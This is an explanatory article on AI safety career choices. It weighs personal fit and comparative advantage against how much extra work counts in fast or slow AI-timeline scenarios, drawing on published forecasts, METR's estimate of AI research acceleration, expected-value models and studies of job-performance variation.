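# Personal fit, comparative advantage and scenario leverage in AI safety careers

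## What is the choice between personal fit and scenario leverage?

Personal fit and scenario leverage are two considerations in choosing work that reduces the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Personal fit is how productive someone would be in a job over time, compared with the other people likely to take it. Scenario leverage is how much one extra average worker would improve the outcome if AI development took a particular course. Often both favor the same job. They conflict when a person's best skills suit a future that is fairly likely but hard for one more worker to change, while people with other skills could have more influence in a less likely future.

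A lawyer with ten years' experience in product liability could help a legislature write rules on who pays when an AI system causes damage. This is slow work, because the rules have to pass through committees, agencies and courts. If AI companies hand most of their research to AI systems within two or three years, her rules may come into force after the decisions that mattered. She could retrain for technical research instead, but she would start as a beginner.

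A security engineer who protects hospital networks has an easier switch. He could keep defending hospitals against attackers who use AI tools, or join an AI company and build barriers that prevent outsiders from stealing a model and prevent the model from exceeding its permissions. Much of what he knows is useful in both jobs.

The third person is 24 and has just finished a master's degree in machine learning. She has no track record from which to judge what she is best at, and her choice is mostly about timing. She can start now as a junior safety researcher, or spend five years on a doctorate and be far more useful in 2031, though that may be too late.

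### The basic terms

A scenario is one possible course of AI development, defined by its speed and main source of harm. In a fast scenario, AI systems take over most AI research within a few years, and the main danger is that people lose control of them. In a slow scenario, transformative AI (AI that changes civilisation about as much as industrialisation did) takes a decade or more to arrive, so institutions have time to respond. In a misuse-dominated scenario, most of the harm comes from people who use AI to attack or defraud others, or to seize power. A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to transformative AI arriving at various dates.

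The marginal impact of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the lawyer would draft ten sound provisions a year in a post where the runner-up would have drafted eight. Her direct contribution is two provisions a year. A full account adds whatever the runner-up now does elsewhere and subtracts what the lawyer would have done in her own next-best job. Fit is therefore relative to the other candidates, and an excellent lawyer adds little to a post that has many excellent applicants.

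Scenario leverage applies the same marginal reasoning to a whole scenario. It is how much difference one more average worker would make if that scenario turned out to be the real one. It leaves out how likely the scenario is and how good the particular person is, so anyone choosing what to work on has to consider both separately. Neglectedness, meaning how little work a problem receives, usually raises leverage because the first people to arrive can take the most valuable undone tasks.

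Career capital is the stock of skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that raises a person's later impact. It takes years to build, so its value depends heavily on timelines. The *Starter guide* from 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, divides the typical career into three stages: exploring until about 24, investing in career capital from 25 to 35, and using it from 36 onwards. The machine-learning graduate, who is 24 in 2026, would reach the third stage in 2038.

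### Speed and the source of harm are separate

AI progress could be rapid or gradual, and in either case the harm could come from runaway machines or from human criminals.

| | Loss of control does most harm | Misuse does most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Within a few years | AI systems that automate research become too capable for their developers to oversee | The leaders of one company use a vast AI workforce to take power |
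| A decade or more | People hand over decisions bit by bit until they cannot take them back | Fraud, hacking and engineered pathogens become steadily cheaper |

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described several of these possibilities in a 2026 interview with the organization. He ranked loss of control as probably the most important and neglected risk. But he also warned that rapid automation could give a single company an AI workforce larger than today's entire human workforce. He thought countering such concentrations of power would take many people without technical training, so there would be social and political work to do even if AI moves fast.

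AI developers, too, assess the two sources of harm side by side. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately assesses the same model for misuse (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and for loss of control. Misuse is not a more distant problem than loss of control.

The distinction matters to all three people, though in different ways. The security engineer most needs to know whether the attacker will be a criminal with an AI tool or the AI system itself. The lawyer's prospects depend more on how much time she has, since legislation takes years whatever the harm. Concluding that misuse is the greater danger would not tell her whether she has ten years to work in.

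### Where the two pieces of advice come from

The best-known version of the advice to follow one's fit comes from the 80,000 Hours career guide, which presents a career's impact as the product of four factors: how pressing the problem is, how effective the chosen solution is, how much leverage the person has, and how well the person fits the work. "Leverage" here means the money, attention and skill that someone can direct towards a solution. It differs from scenario leverage because someone like a senior civil servant has plenty of it in any scenario.

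Because the factors multiply, being half as productive in a job cancels out the gain from addressing a problem twice as pressing. The organisation thought people could often find a path ten times better on at least one factor, and it expected the choice of problem to matter most. It advised finding several promising options first, then choosing among them by expected fit.

In an older version of the framework, as described in an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the adviser adds up three factors (career capital, the impact of the role itself and supportive working conditions) and multiplies the sum by personal fit. Suppose a lawyer is choosing between a research post that scores 4, 5 and 3, a total of 12, and a legal post that scores 3, 3 and 3, a total of 9. If her fit is 0.5 for research and 1 for law, the research post comes to 6 and the legal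 post to 9. Her weaker fit for research halves the value of everything that post offers, including the career capital she would gain there. A later extension added both relative fit (a person's comparative advantage within the effective altruism community) and the effect of a person's choices on that community's ability to coordinate.

Neither version has a separate factor for the scenario, so someone who thinks fast scenarios deserve extra weight has to count this as part of how pressing the problem is. 80,000 Hours' own view of that factor became much more specific in 2025. That year, its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. AI risk had topped its list of problems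 since 2016, but it now considered the problem more urgent. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before, and it saw a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms became fixed.

The last of these reasons is an argument from leverage, since it concerns how much effort can change now compared with later. Others go further and advise people to act as if the shortest scenario were the real one, because the world would be least prepared for it. Todd reported that view in his interview, but he thought most people should not plan as though only the next three years mattered.

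80,000 Hours also allowed for personal fit in its 2025 announcement. It described its new strategy as a bet that might not pay off, and it did not think that everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. In January 2026 it changed the announcement's reference to "AGI by 2030" to "within the next decade". It now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives each period a probability of less than half.

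### How likely fast and slow scenarios looked in 2026

Many forecasts concern the automation of AI research because it could set off a feedback loop. According to Todd, once an AI system can do the work of an AI researcher, a company can run many copies at once, perhaps the equivalent of 10 million researchers on today's chips, which would expand the research workforce about a thousandfold. Progress would not speed up by the same factor, because the supply of chips would still limit how many experiments the copies could run. Todd cited an estimate from Forethought, a research organisation, that five years' worth of progress in one year is quite plausible.

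Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has made one of the boldest forecasts of this milestone. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance at 60% or more by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30%. Clark bases his case partly on public measurements. In 2022, AI systems succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person around 30 seconds, and by the spring of 2026 they did so on tasks that would take about 12 hours. He also argued that the field advances mostly by enlarging a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so automating this work may not require radical new ideas. He was less sure how much of the research itself, as opposed to the engineering, AI could take over.

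Three other forecasters are useful to compare with him. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read story of very rapid progress. Toby Ord is a philosopher who writes on threats to humanity's future. The forecasters use different milestones, so each date makes sense only alongside its milestone.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
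|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027; at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | About 25% within 2.5 years; 50% within 5 years |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
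| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |

Clark and Greenblatt forecast nearly the same milestone, but Clark gives it about a 60% chance by late 2028 and Greenblatt about 25%. That is a real disagreement, even allowing for Clark's slightly looser wording ("could plausibly"). Greenblatt's and Ord's forecasts are harder to compare because Ord's milestone comes later, after AI has begun to change the world outside the laboratory. If the feedback loop is strong, the two milestones might be only a year or so apart. In that case Greenblatt and Ord disagree sharply, because Ord gives transformative AI only about a 20% chance within five years. But if chips, experiments and factories slow progress, research could be automated by 2031 with the transformation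 still many years off.

For someone choosing a career, the width of these distributions matters as much as their midpoints. Ord's median is twelve years away, so on his figures a slow scenario is somewhat more likely than not. Kokotajlo is well known for predicting short timelines, but he gives about a one in four chance to dates after the next two US presidential terms. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, yet thinks it 73% likely that the milestone will not have arrived by then. A lawyer who planned around any one of these dates would probably have the wrong year.

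All four forecasts are only about speed. They give no probability that misuse will do more harm than loss of control, so readers can't infer the likelihood of a misuse-dominated scenario from a timeline.

### Evidence on the pace of AI research

In November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear answers, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index of model capabilities that Anthropic maintains.

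METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the company's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. The effect is large but falls well short of Clark's milestone, in which no human takes part.

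The estimate is also sensitive to method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders can do little to settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. On METR's independence, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their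 models and free usage.

Google's October 2026 report gave a different account of work at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. Both findings can be true because the steps that remain slow limit the speed of the whole project. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 3% of the original time, but everything else still takes 70%, so the whole project runs only about 1.4 times as fast.

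Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. This is hard to reconcile with the October finding unless much changed in between, or he meant help with particular tasks rather than a faster overall pace. An interview remark carries less weight than a formal assessment, though the October assessment was also the company's judgement of itself.

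METR's result gives the lawyer a reason to put somewhat more weight on fast scenarios than she would have in the spring, when Clark published his forecast. It is weaker evidence about the whole industry, because it comes from one company and Google reported no comparable speed-up.

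## Why work on the scenario where effort counts most?

METR's finding bears on how likely a fast scenario is, but a person can think a fast scenario unlikely and still prepare for it, because one extra worker might change much more there. Suppose the lawyer gives a fast scenario a 20% chance and a slow one 80%, and that a year of average work would cut the risk of catastrophe by five units in the fast scenario and one unit in the slow one. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit from preparing for the fast scenario and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units from preparing for the slow one. Preparing for the fast scenario is slightly better because its advantage in leverage (five to one) is larger than the odds against it (four to one).

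The argument is that the value of preparing for a scenario is its probability multiplied by its leverage, and that fast scenarios have enough extra leverage to outweigh their lower probability. Few people dispute the multiplication, although it needs adjusting when work meant for one scenario also helps in another. Most disagreement is about whether fast scenarios have that much more leverage.

Greenblatt defended the argument in a 2026 reply to Ord, who had urged people to plan for a wide range of dates rather than a single one. Greenblatt accepted the wide range but still thought that most people, or at least most of the field's best labour, should focus on short timelines. His own forecast, an even chance of automated AI research within five years, makes this easy to justify. Ord's figure is about 20%, though for a later milestone. At that probability, a scenario that arrives within five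 years would need more than four times the leverage of the later ones to justify that focus.

### Why fast scenarios might offer more leverage

Fewer people will have the chance to work on a problem that arrives in 2028 than on one that arrives in 2045. In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Oscar Delaney lists this neglectedness first among the reasons to act on shorter timelines. He adds that the world is not taking a near-term intelligence explosion (rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) very seriously, so the people who take it seriously have outsized influence.

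How much this matters depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a simple model in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, even to the nearest power of ten, so each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which makes one extra researcher-year worth about ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

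A person preparing for AI that arrives soon also has a better idea of what to prepare for. The leading companies, their training methods and the politicians in charge will probably be much the same in 2028 as they are now. By 2040, engineers may have replaced large language models with something else, and the balance of power between countries may have shifted. Greenblatt made this point to Ord and added that people think more practically about things that are close at hand. Predictability matters more to an engineer who secures a particular company's data centres than to a lawyer who drafts a general duty of care, because the engineer's work depends much more on that company still mattering.

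Greenblatt's next reason was that he thinks AI is more dangerous if it arrives soon, and that most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater. He said this depends on his views about the risk and about which work is best. In a related argument that Delaney calls "firefighting", most of the danger may lie in unusually early scenarios if catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall. Suppose a fast scenario has a 25% chance of happening and would end in catastrophe 40% of the time, while a slow one has a 75% chance of happening and would end in catastrophe 5% of the time. The total risk is just under 14%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the fast scenario. But this only measures where the danger lies, and one more worker may be able to remove very little of it.

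The remaining reason is that someone who prepares for a fast scenario that does not come still has years to change course, while someone who wrongly prepares for a slow one does not. It therefore seems sensible to do the urgent work first and leave the rest until there is evidence that it will be needed. The weakness of this reasoning is that some work has to start early to finish at all. Delaney's example is community building, which takes years of sequential effort and cannot be rushed at the end.

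Delaney also lists reasons to focus on longer timelines. Some international agreements may succeed only after a long series of steps. Many people in the field are still junior and would have more influence if AI arrived later. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept advice on AI safety rules may see better political opportunities in longer timelines. Delaney judged the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines a bit stronger overall and suggested planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

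This adjustment is small for people who already expect AI soon. Kokotajlo would move his planning date a year or two earlier, from his median of 2030 to around the start of 2029. Ord would move his about five years earlier, from his median of 2038 to his 30th percentile of about 2033, assuming his probability rises evenly between the five-year mark and his median.

### Two attempts to put numbers on it

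Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives soon, within 20 years of 2015, with AI that arrives later, in the five decades after that. He expressed the value of extra work on the early problem, relative to the later one, as a product of three ratios:

value of soon ÷ value of later = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r is the total amount of work the problem will receive before someone needs the solution. The last ratio is inverted because a unit of work counts for less when many others are contributing.

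He asked researchers at the institute for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to about 3.3. So although these researchers thought early AI was only about a fifth as likely as later AI, their estimates imply that extra work on it is about three times as valuable.

That calculation leaves out the possibility that work done now attracts more workers later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model, in which each field grows exponentially from the work already done. Someone who enlarges a field by 1% now leaves it 1% larger at every later date, so the value of the contribution depends only on its size relative to past work, not on when AI arrives. The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had already received three times as much work as the early one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on later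 AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. The inputs were also very uncertain, and researchers' estimates of the ratio of total work ran from 1.4 to 30. With the other inputs held at their medians, the first model's result ranges from about 0.5, which favours work on later AI, to about 10, which strongly favours work on early AI. He cautiously concluded that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. This is more encouraging for someone whose skills suit a slow scenario than the headline figure of 3.3.

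The 2015 probabilities are now badly out of date. The report's early period ends in 2035, and Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both think their milestones will more likely than not have arrived by then. Early AI has become much more likely, which by itself raises the value of preparing for it. But many more people work on AI safety now than in 2015, so the old estimates of neglectedness are also out of date.

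Trevor Levin made a more recent calculation in *Timelines to what?* (2026). He argued that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, since some will come years after AI reaches any given level of ability. In conversation with him, Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution for when those decisions will happen. Levin then tripled the weight of the years before 2029, cut the weight of the years after 2036 to a third, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

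| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The years before 2029 go from the smallest share to the largest entirely because of the multipliers in the leverage column, so anyone who uses the table to choose a job is relying mostly on those numbers. Levin said he derived them crudely from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and that they could be totally wrong. With less extreme multipliers of 1.5 and two-thirds, the years before 2029 would get 24% and the years after 2036 would get 28%.

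### "Playing to your outs"

Greater danger does not always mean greater leverage, and very pessimistic people use this to argue for working on slow scenarios. They call this "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Jeffrey Ladish used it in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field who thought humanity very likely doomed. Ladish explained that a player who is far behind gains little by limiting the damage, and should work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plan for one of them to turn up, even if that is unlikely.

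Ladish wrote about staying motivated against long odds, and Delaney applies the idea to timelines. Someone who expects catastrophe in almost every fast scenario should also expect that, if humanity survives, AI probably arrived slowly. That person may do more good by preparing for slow scenarios, where success is still possible.

Delaney links this to the logistic success curve, an S-shaped curve on which effort changes the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%. In the usual version, each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of success. If the chance of success is p, the gain from one more unit is proportional to p × (1 − p). A pessimist might give humanity a 2% chance of surviving a fast scenario and a 50% chance of surviving a slow one. The products are about 0.02 and 0.25, so an extra worker achieves roughly 13 times as much in the slow scenario.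 Even if the pessimist thought the fast scenario nine times as likely, an extra worker would still achieve more, on expectation, by working on the slow one.

An optimist might put the chance of survival at 60% in the fast scenario and 95% in the slow one. The products are then 0.24 and about 0.05, so an extra worker achieves about five times as much in the fast scenario. The optimist and the pessimist use the same curve and agree that fast scenarios are more dangerous, but they reach opposite conclusions because the pessimist thinks a fast scenario is nearly hopeless.

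This reasoning is easy to misuse. Ladish acknowledged that people might plan around "comfortable improbabilities", convenient assumptions that make a hard problem look manageable. In his view, people could reasonably plan around something unlikely if humanity needs it to survive, but not merely because it would make their own plan work. The lawyer is at risk of making this mistake because a slow scenario would suit her skills. She can appeal to her outs only if she independently believes that work on fast scenarios has almost no chance of succeeding.

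### The value of the future that survives

The calculations so far count only whether humanity avoids catastrophe. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, and Mia Taylor argue that the date when AI arrives also affects how good the future will be if humanity keeps control. They consider three dates for the full automation of AI research and development.

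If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have built it. The world will look much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on it and little use of AI by governments. Progress will probably then accelerate sharply, because better software alone can drive it. People working on AI safety will have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.

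By the end of 2035, society will have had most of a decade to get used to AI at roughly today's level. The United States will probably still lead, but there is a substantial chance that China will. Today's leading companies may no longer be in the lead, perhaps after a slump in the industry. MacAskill and Taylor expect progress after automation to be slower than in the 2027 scenario.

In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Researchers will have had about twenty more years to understand the problem, and they may be able to assign large numbers of human-level AI workers to it before more capable AI exists. The 2027 scenario is usually described as fast and the 2045 scenario as slow, while 2035 is near the border.

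MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways of doing good. One is to reduce the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The other is to improve the future if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. In a footnote to the EA Forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, they measure value on a scale from 0 (the future after a takeover) to 1 (the best future people could achieve).

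If S is the chance of avoiding takeover and V is the value of the future without one, the expected value of the future is S × V. Reducing takeover risk by a small amount therefore adds that amount times V, and raising V by a small amount adds that amount times S. If S is 0.8 and V is 0.25, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, while raising V by 0.01 adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. This calculation leaves out how hard each change is to achieve, but because the value of preventing takeover depends on V, people who work on prevention should care what sort of future follows.

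To estimate V for each date, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed how likely civilisation was to clear each of four hurdles, assuming it had cleared the earlier ones.

| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all resources) | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
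| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Reflecting well on those values and striking bargains between groups that hold different ones | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

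Taylor's estimates for the concentration of power show why the middle date does best. In the 2027 scenario, she gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and China a 10% chance. She put the risk of extreme concentration at 22% under American dominance and about 50% under Chinese dominance. The total risk is therefore 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of clearing the first hurdle. By 2035, the risk under American dominance falls to 10% because institutions have had longer to prepare, but China's chance of dominance rises to 30%. By 2045, China's chance of dominance reaches 50%, which outweighs the further improvement in the United States.

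The low value of the 2045 scenario therefore depends heavily on the judgement that Chinese dominance is more likely than American dominance to lead to extreme concentration. If the two were equally likely to do so, Taylor's 75% for that year would rise to about 94%. MacAskill also assumed that the risk was higher in China, putting it at 50% there and between 10% and 20% in the United States.

### How much better at 2027 a person has to be

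For someone trying to prevent a takeover, dividing the 2035 value by the 2027 value shows how much more they would need to cut the risk in the 2027 scenario to favour working on it. On Taylor's figures the ratio is 1.29, so they should favour the 2027 scenario only if they could cut takeover risk at least 29% more there than in the 2035 scenario. On MacAskill's figures the ratio is 1.54, so they would need to cut it at least 54% more. For example, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, or about 1.5 on MacAskill's.

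MacAskill's figures are about a quarter as high as Taylor's, mostly because he is much less hopeful that people with good enough values will hold power. This gap hardly affects the threshold, which depends on how the dates compare. The gap would matter more to someone choosing between preventing takeovers and improving the future, since MacAskill sees far more room for improvement.

Using the same method to compare 2045 with 2035, MacAskill and Taylor concluded that a person would have to achieve 58% to 93% more risk reduction in the 2045 scenario to prefer it. The upper figure looks too high, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would reduce her threshold from 93% to about 75%, which still favors 2035, the middle date.

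None of these thresholds account for how likely each date is, as MacAskill and Taylor made clear. For someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one, the ratios double, so they would need to cut takeover risk about 2.6 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one on Taylor's figures, or 3.1 times as much on MacAskill's.

Some forecasters have moved towards earlier dates since the note came out in January. In April, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Kokotajlo and two colleagues reported in their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, an AI company would reach the Automated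 Coder milestone in mid-2027, meaning it would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Full automation of research is a harder milestone, and their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but these updates make it harder to dismiss the earliest scenario as too improbable to plan for.

MacAskill and Taylor had little confidence in their own numbers. They called the note rough and many of its probabilities illegible guesses. They at first expected later dates to bring better futures, because the early scenarios seemed chaotic, but changed their minds after considering how much more influence China might have later. They also said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 scenario come out best.

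The arithmetic supports them. Most of MacAskill's 54% comes from the last two hurdles, which concern people's values and how well they reflect on them. He was particularly unsure about reflection. If he had given 2027 and 2035 the same probability of clearing that hurdle, his threshold would have been about 30%. They thought their most important contribution was the idea that anyone who prevents a takeover should also consider how good the resulting future would be.

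### The answer depends on who is asking

Whether a person can meet the threshold depends on what they can offer. MacAskill and Taylor thought it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once could reduce risk enough in the 2027 scenario to make working on it their best choice. If AI arrives that soon, skilled people are likely to be scarcer than money, because there won't be time to train many newcomers. The end of 2027 is now about thirteen months away, so the need to start at once rules out more people than it did when the note was published.

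Funders face different considerations, and on balance MacAskill and Taylor advised them to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before the end of 2027, but by 2035 there would be more organisations to support and more trained researchers to hire. MacAskill and Taylor put the effective altruism community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year, a rate that would make its resources roughly two to six times as large between 2027 and 2035. If AI progress is gradual enough, funders could also pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers, without the delays of recruiting people. On the other hand, other governments and philanthropists will also have more time to act, which leaves less for each funder to add.

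They gave different advice again to people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover. This work pays off only if humanity keeps control, and they thought that more likely if AI arrives later, because safety research will have advanced and a slower rise in ability will give developers more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. However, current models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which may make it easier to give them human values than it would be with some future technique.

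MacAskill and Taylor were unsure whether one person could improve the future more at an earlier or a later date. Researchers have only recently begun to study threats such as AI-enabled coups in depth, so another ten or twenty years could reveal much better things to do. But people who care about these problems currently have close ties to the leading AI companies, and they would probably lose influence if a government or Chinese developers took over the leading projects. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommended focusing on later dates, such as 2045, because the greater chance of avoiding takeover was the clearer consideration. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt called this argument for later dates the counterargument he found most sympathetic. He doubted that so much work should go to improving the future and that such work has more leverage later, but he was very uncertain about both.

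Delaney went further, writing that people with identical forecasts should still specialise in different timelines. He thought staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Scenario leverage is an estimate for the average worker, and few people are average in every scenario. The security engineer could be protecting an AI company's models within months. The lawyer would have almost nothing to contribute to a scenario decided in 2027 if she spent that year learning to do technical research, even if an average safety researcher could do more good in that scenario than in any other.

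## How much does personal fit matter?

The lawyer's first calculation favoured preparing for a fast scenario by 1 unit to 0.8, but it assumed her work would be average in both scenarios. If she were more than 25% better at preparing for the slow scenario, that would be the better choice. Cotton-Barratt's first model would favour work on early AI unless she were more than 3.3 times as productive at work on later AI. So it matters whether people's output in a job usually differs by tens of per cent or by several times.

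### Output in ordinary jobs

In 1990, the psychologists Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch gathered the available studies that had measured or counted employees' output. Schmidt and Hunter summarised the results in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). The standard deviation of output, a measure of how much employees differed, was 19% of the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32% in skilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional jobs.

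If output follows a bell curve, a professional at the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above average and produces 48% more than average. A professional at the 16th percentile produces 48% less than average, so the first produces about 2.8 times as much as the second (1.48 ÷ 0.52).

The lawyer's work is professional, so the 48% figure is the closest to her case. If she is at the 84th percentile in legal work and would be average in another job, her advantage of 1.48 outweighs a 25% lead for the fast scenario but is far too small to outweigh a lead of 3.3. These percentiles are approximate because Hunter and his colleagues found that output in the most complex jobs did not appear to follow a bell curve.

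### The dispute over star performers

Some researchers think the bell curve badly understates how well the best workers perform. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, studied 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. They tested whether a bell curve or a power law fitted each sample better. A power law is a heavy-tailed curve in which a few extreme performers account for a large share of the total. According to WGBH's *Put Away the Bell Curve* (2014), the power law fitted better in 186 of the 198 samples.

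The largest study covered 490,185 academics in 54 fields. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the papers each had published in the top five journals of their field between January 2000 and June 2009, and a power law fitted better than a bell curve in every field. In agriculture, a bell curve predicts that about 35 of 25,006 researchers would have ten or more papers, but 460 did. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, 64 had more than ten nominations, where a bell curve predicts five. For politicians, whose performance they measured by elections won or time in office, the power law fitted better in only 31 of 42 samples.

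Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that much of this came from the choice of measures. They set out seven conditions for judging how job performance is distributed. A measure should reflect behaviour, combine many behaviours, include the full range of both performers and performance, cover a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and not be distorted by people's motives. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, they found that measures that broke one or more of these conditions could produce a highly skewed curve, while measures closer to meeting them fitted a bell curve better.

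The academic sample breaks at least one condition because it includes only people who had published in a top-five journal at least once, and so leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Even if research ability followed a bell curve, keeping only its right-hand end would leave many people with one paper and a long tail of people with more.

In basketball, whether performance has a heavy tail depends on how you measure it. O'Boyle and Aguinis used the total points that professional players scored over their careers, while Beck and his colleagues used points per minute on court and found no heavy tail. Better players get more minutes and longer careers, so a modest difference in points per minute can become a very large one in total points.

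Someone who wants to do good cares about totals, but a star player's career total, the heavy-tailed measure, is much larger than the star's marginal contribution. If the star had never played, the coach would have given those minutes to someone else, who would have scored too. The same is true of a researcher whose famous paper came out a few months before a similar one.

### A wider comparison

In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd reviewed this literature for people deciding whom to hire or what career to enter. They gave little weight to the argument over bell curves, partly because they doubted the statistics behind it, and preferred to ask how much better the best performers are than the typical one. The table gives some of their estimates, most of which they calculated from curves that other researchers had fitted.

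| Measure | 90th percentile, as a multiple of the median | 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list (authors with at least six) | 3.8 | 26 |
| Citations over a scientist's career | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Papers over a scientist's career | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 1.4 | 1.7 |
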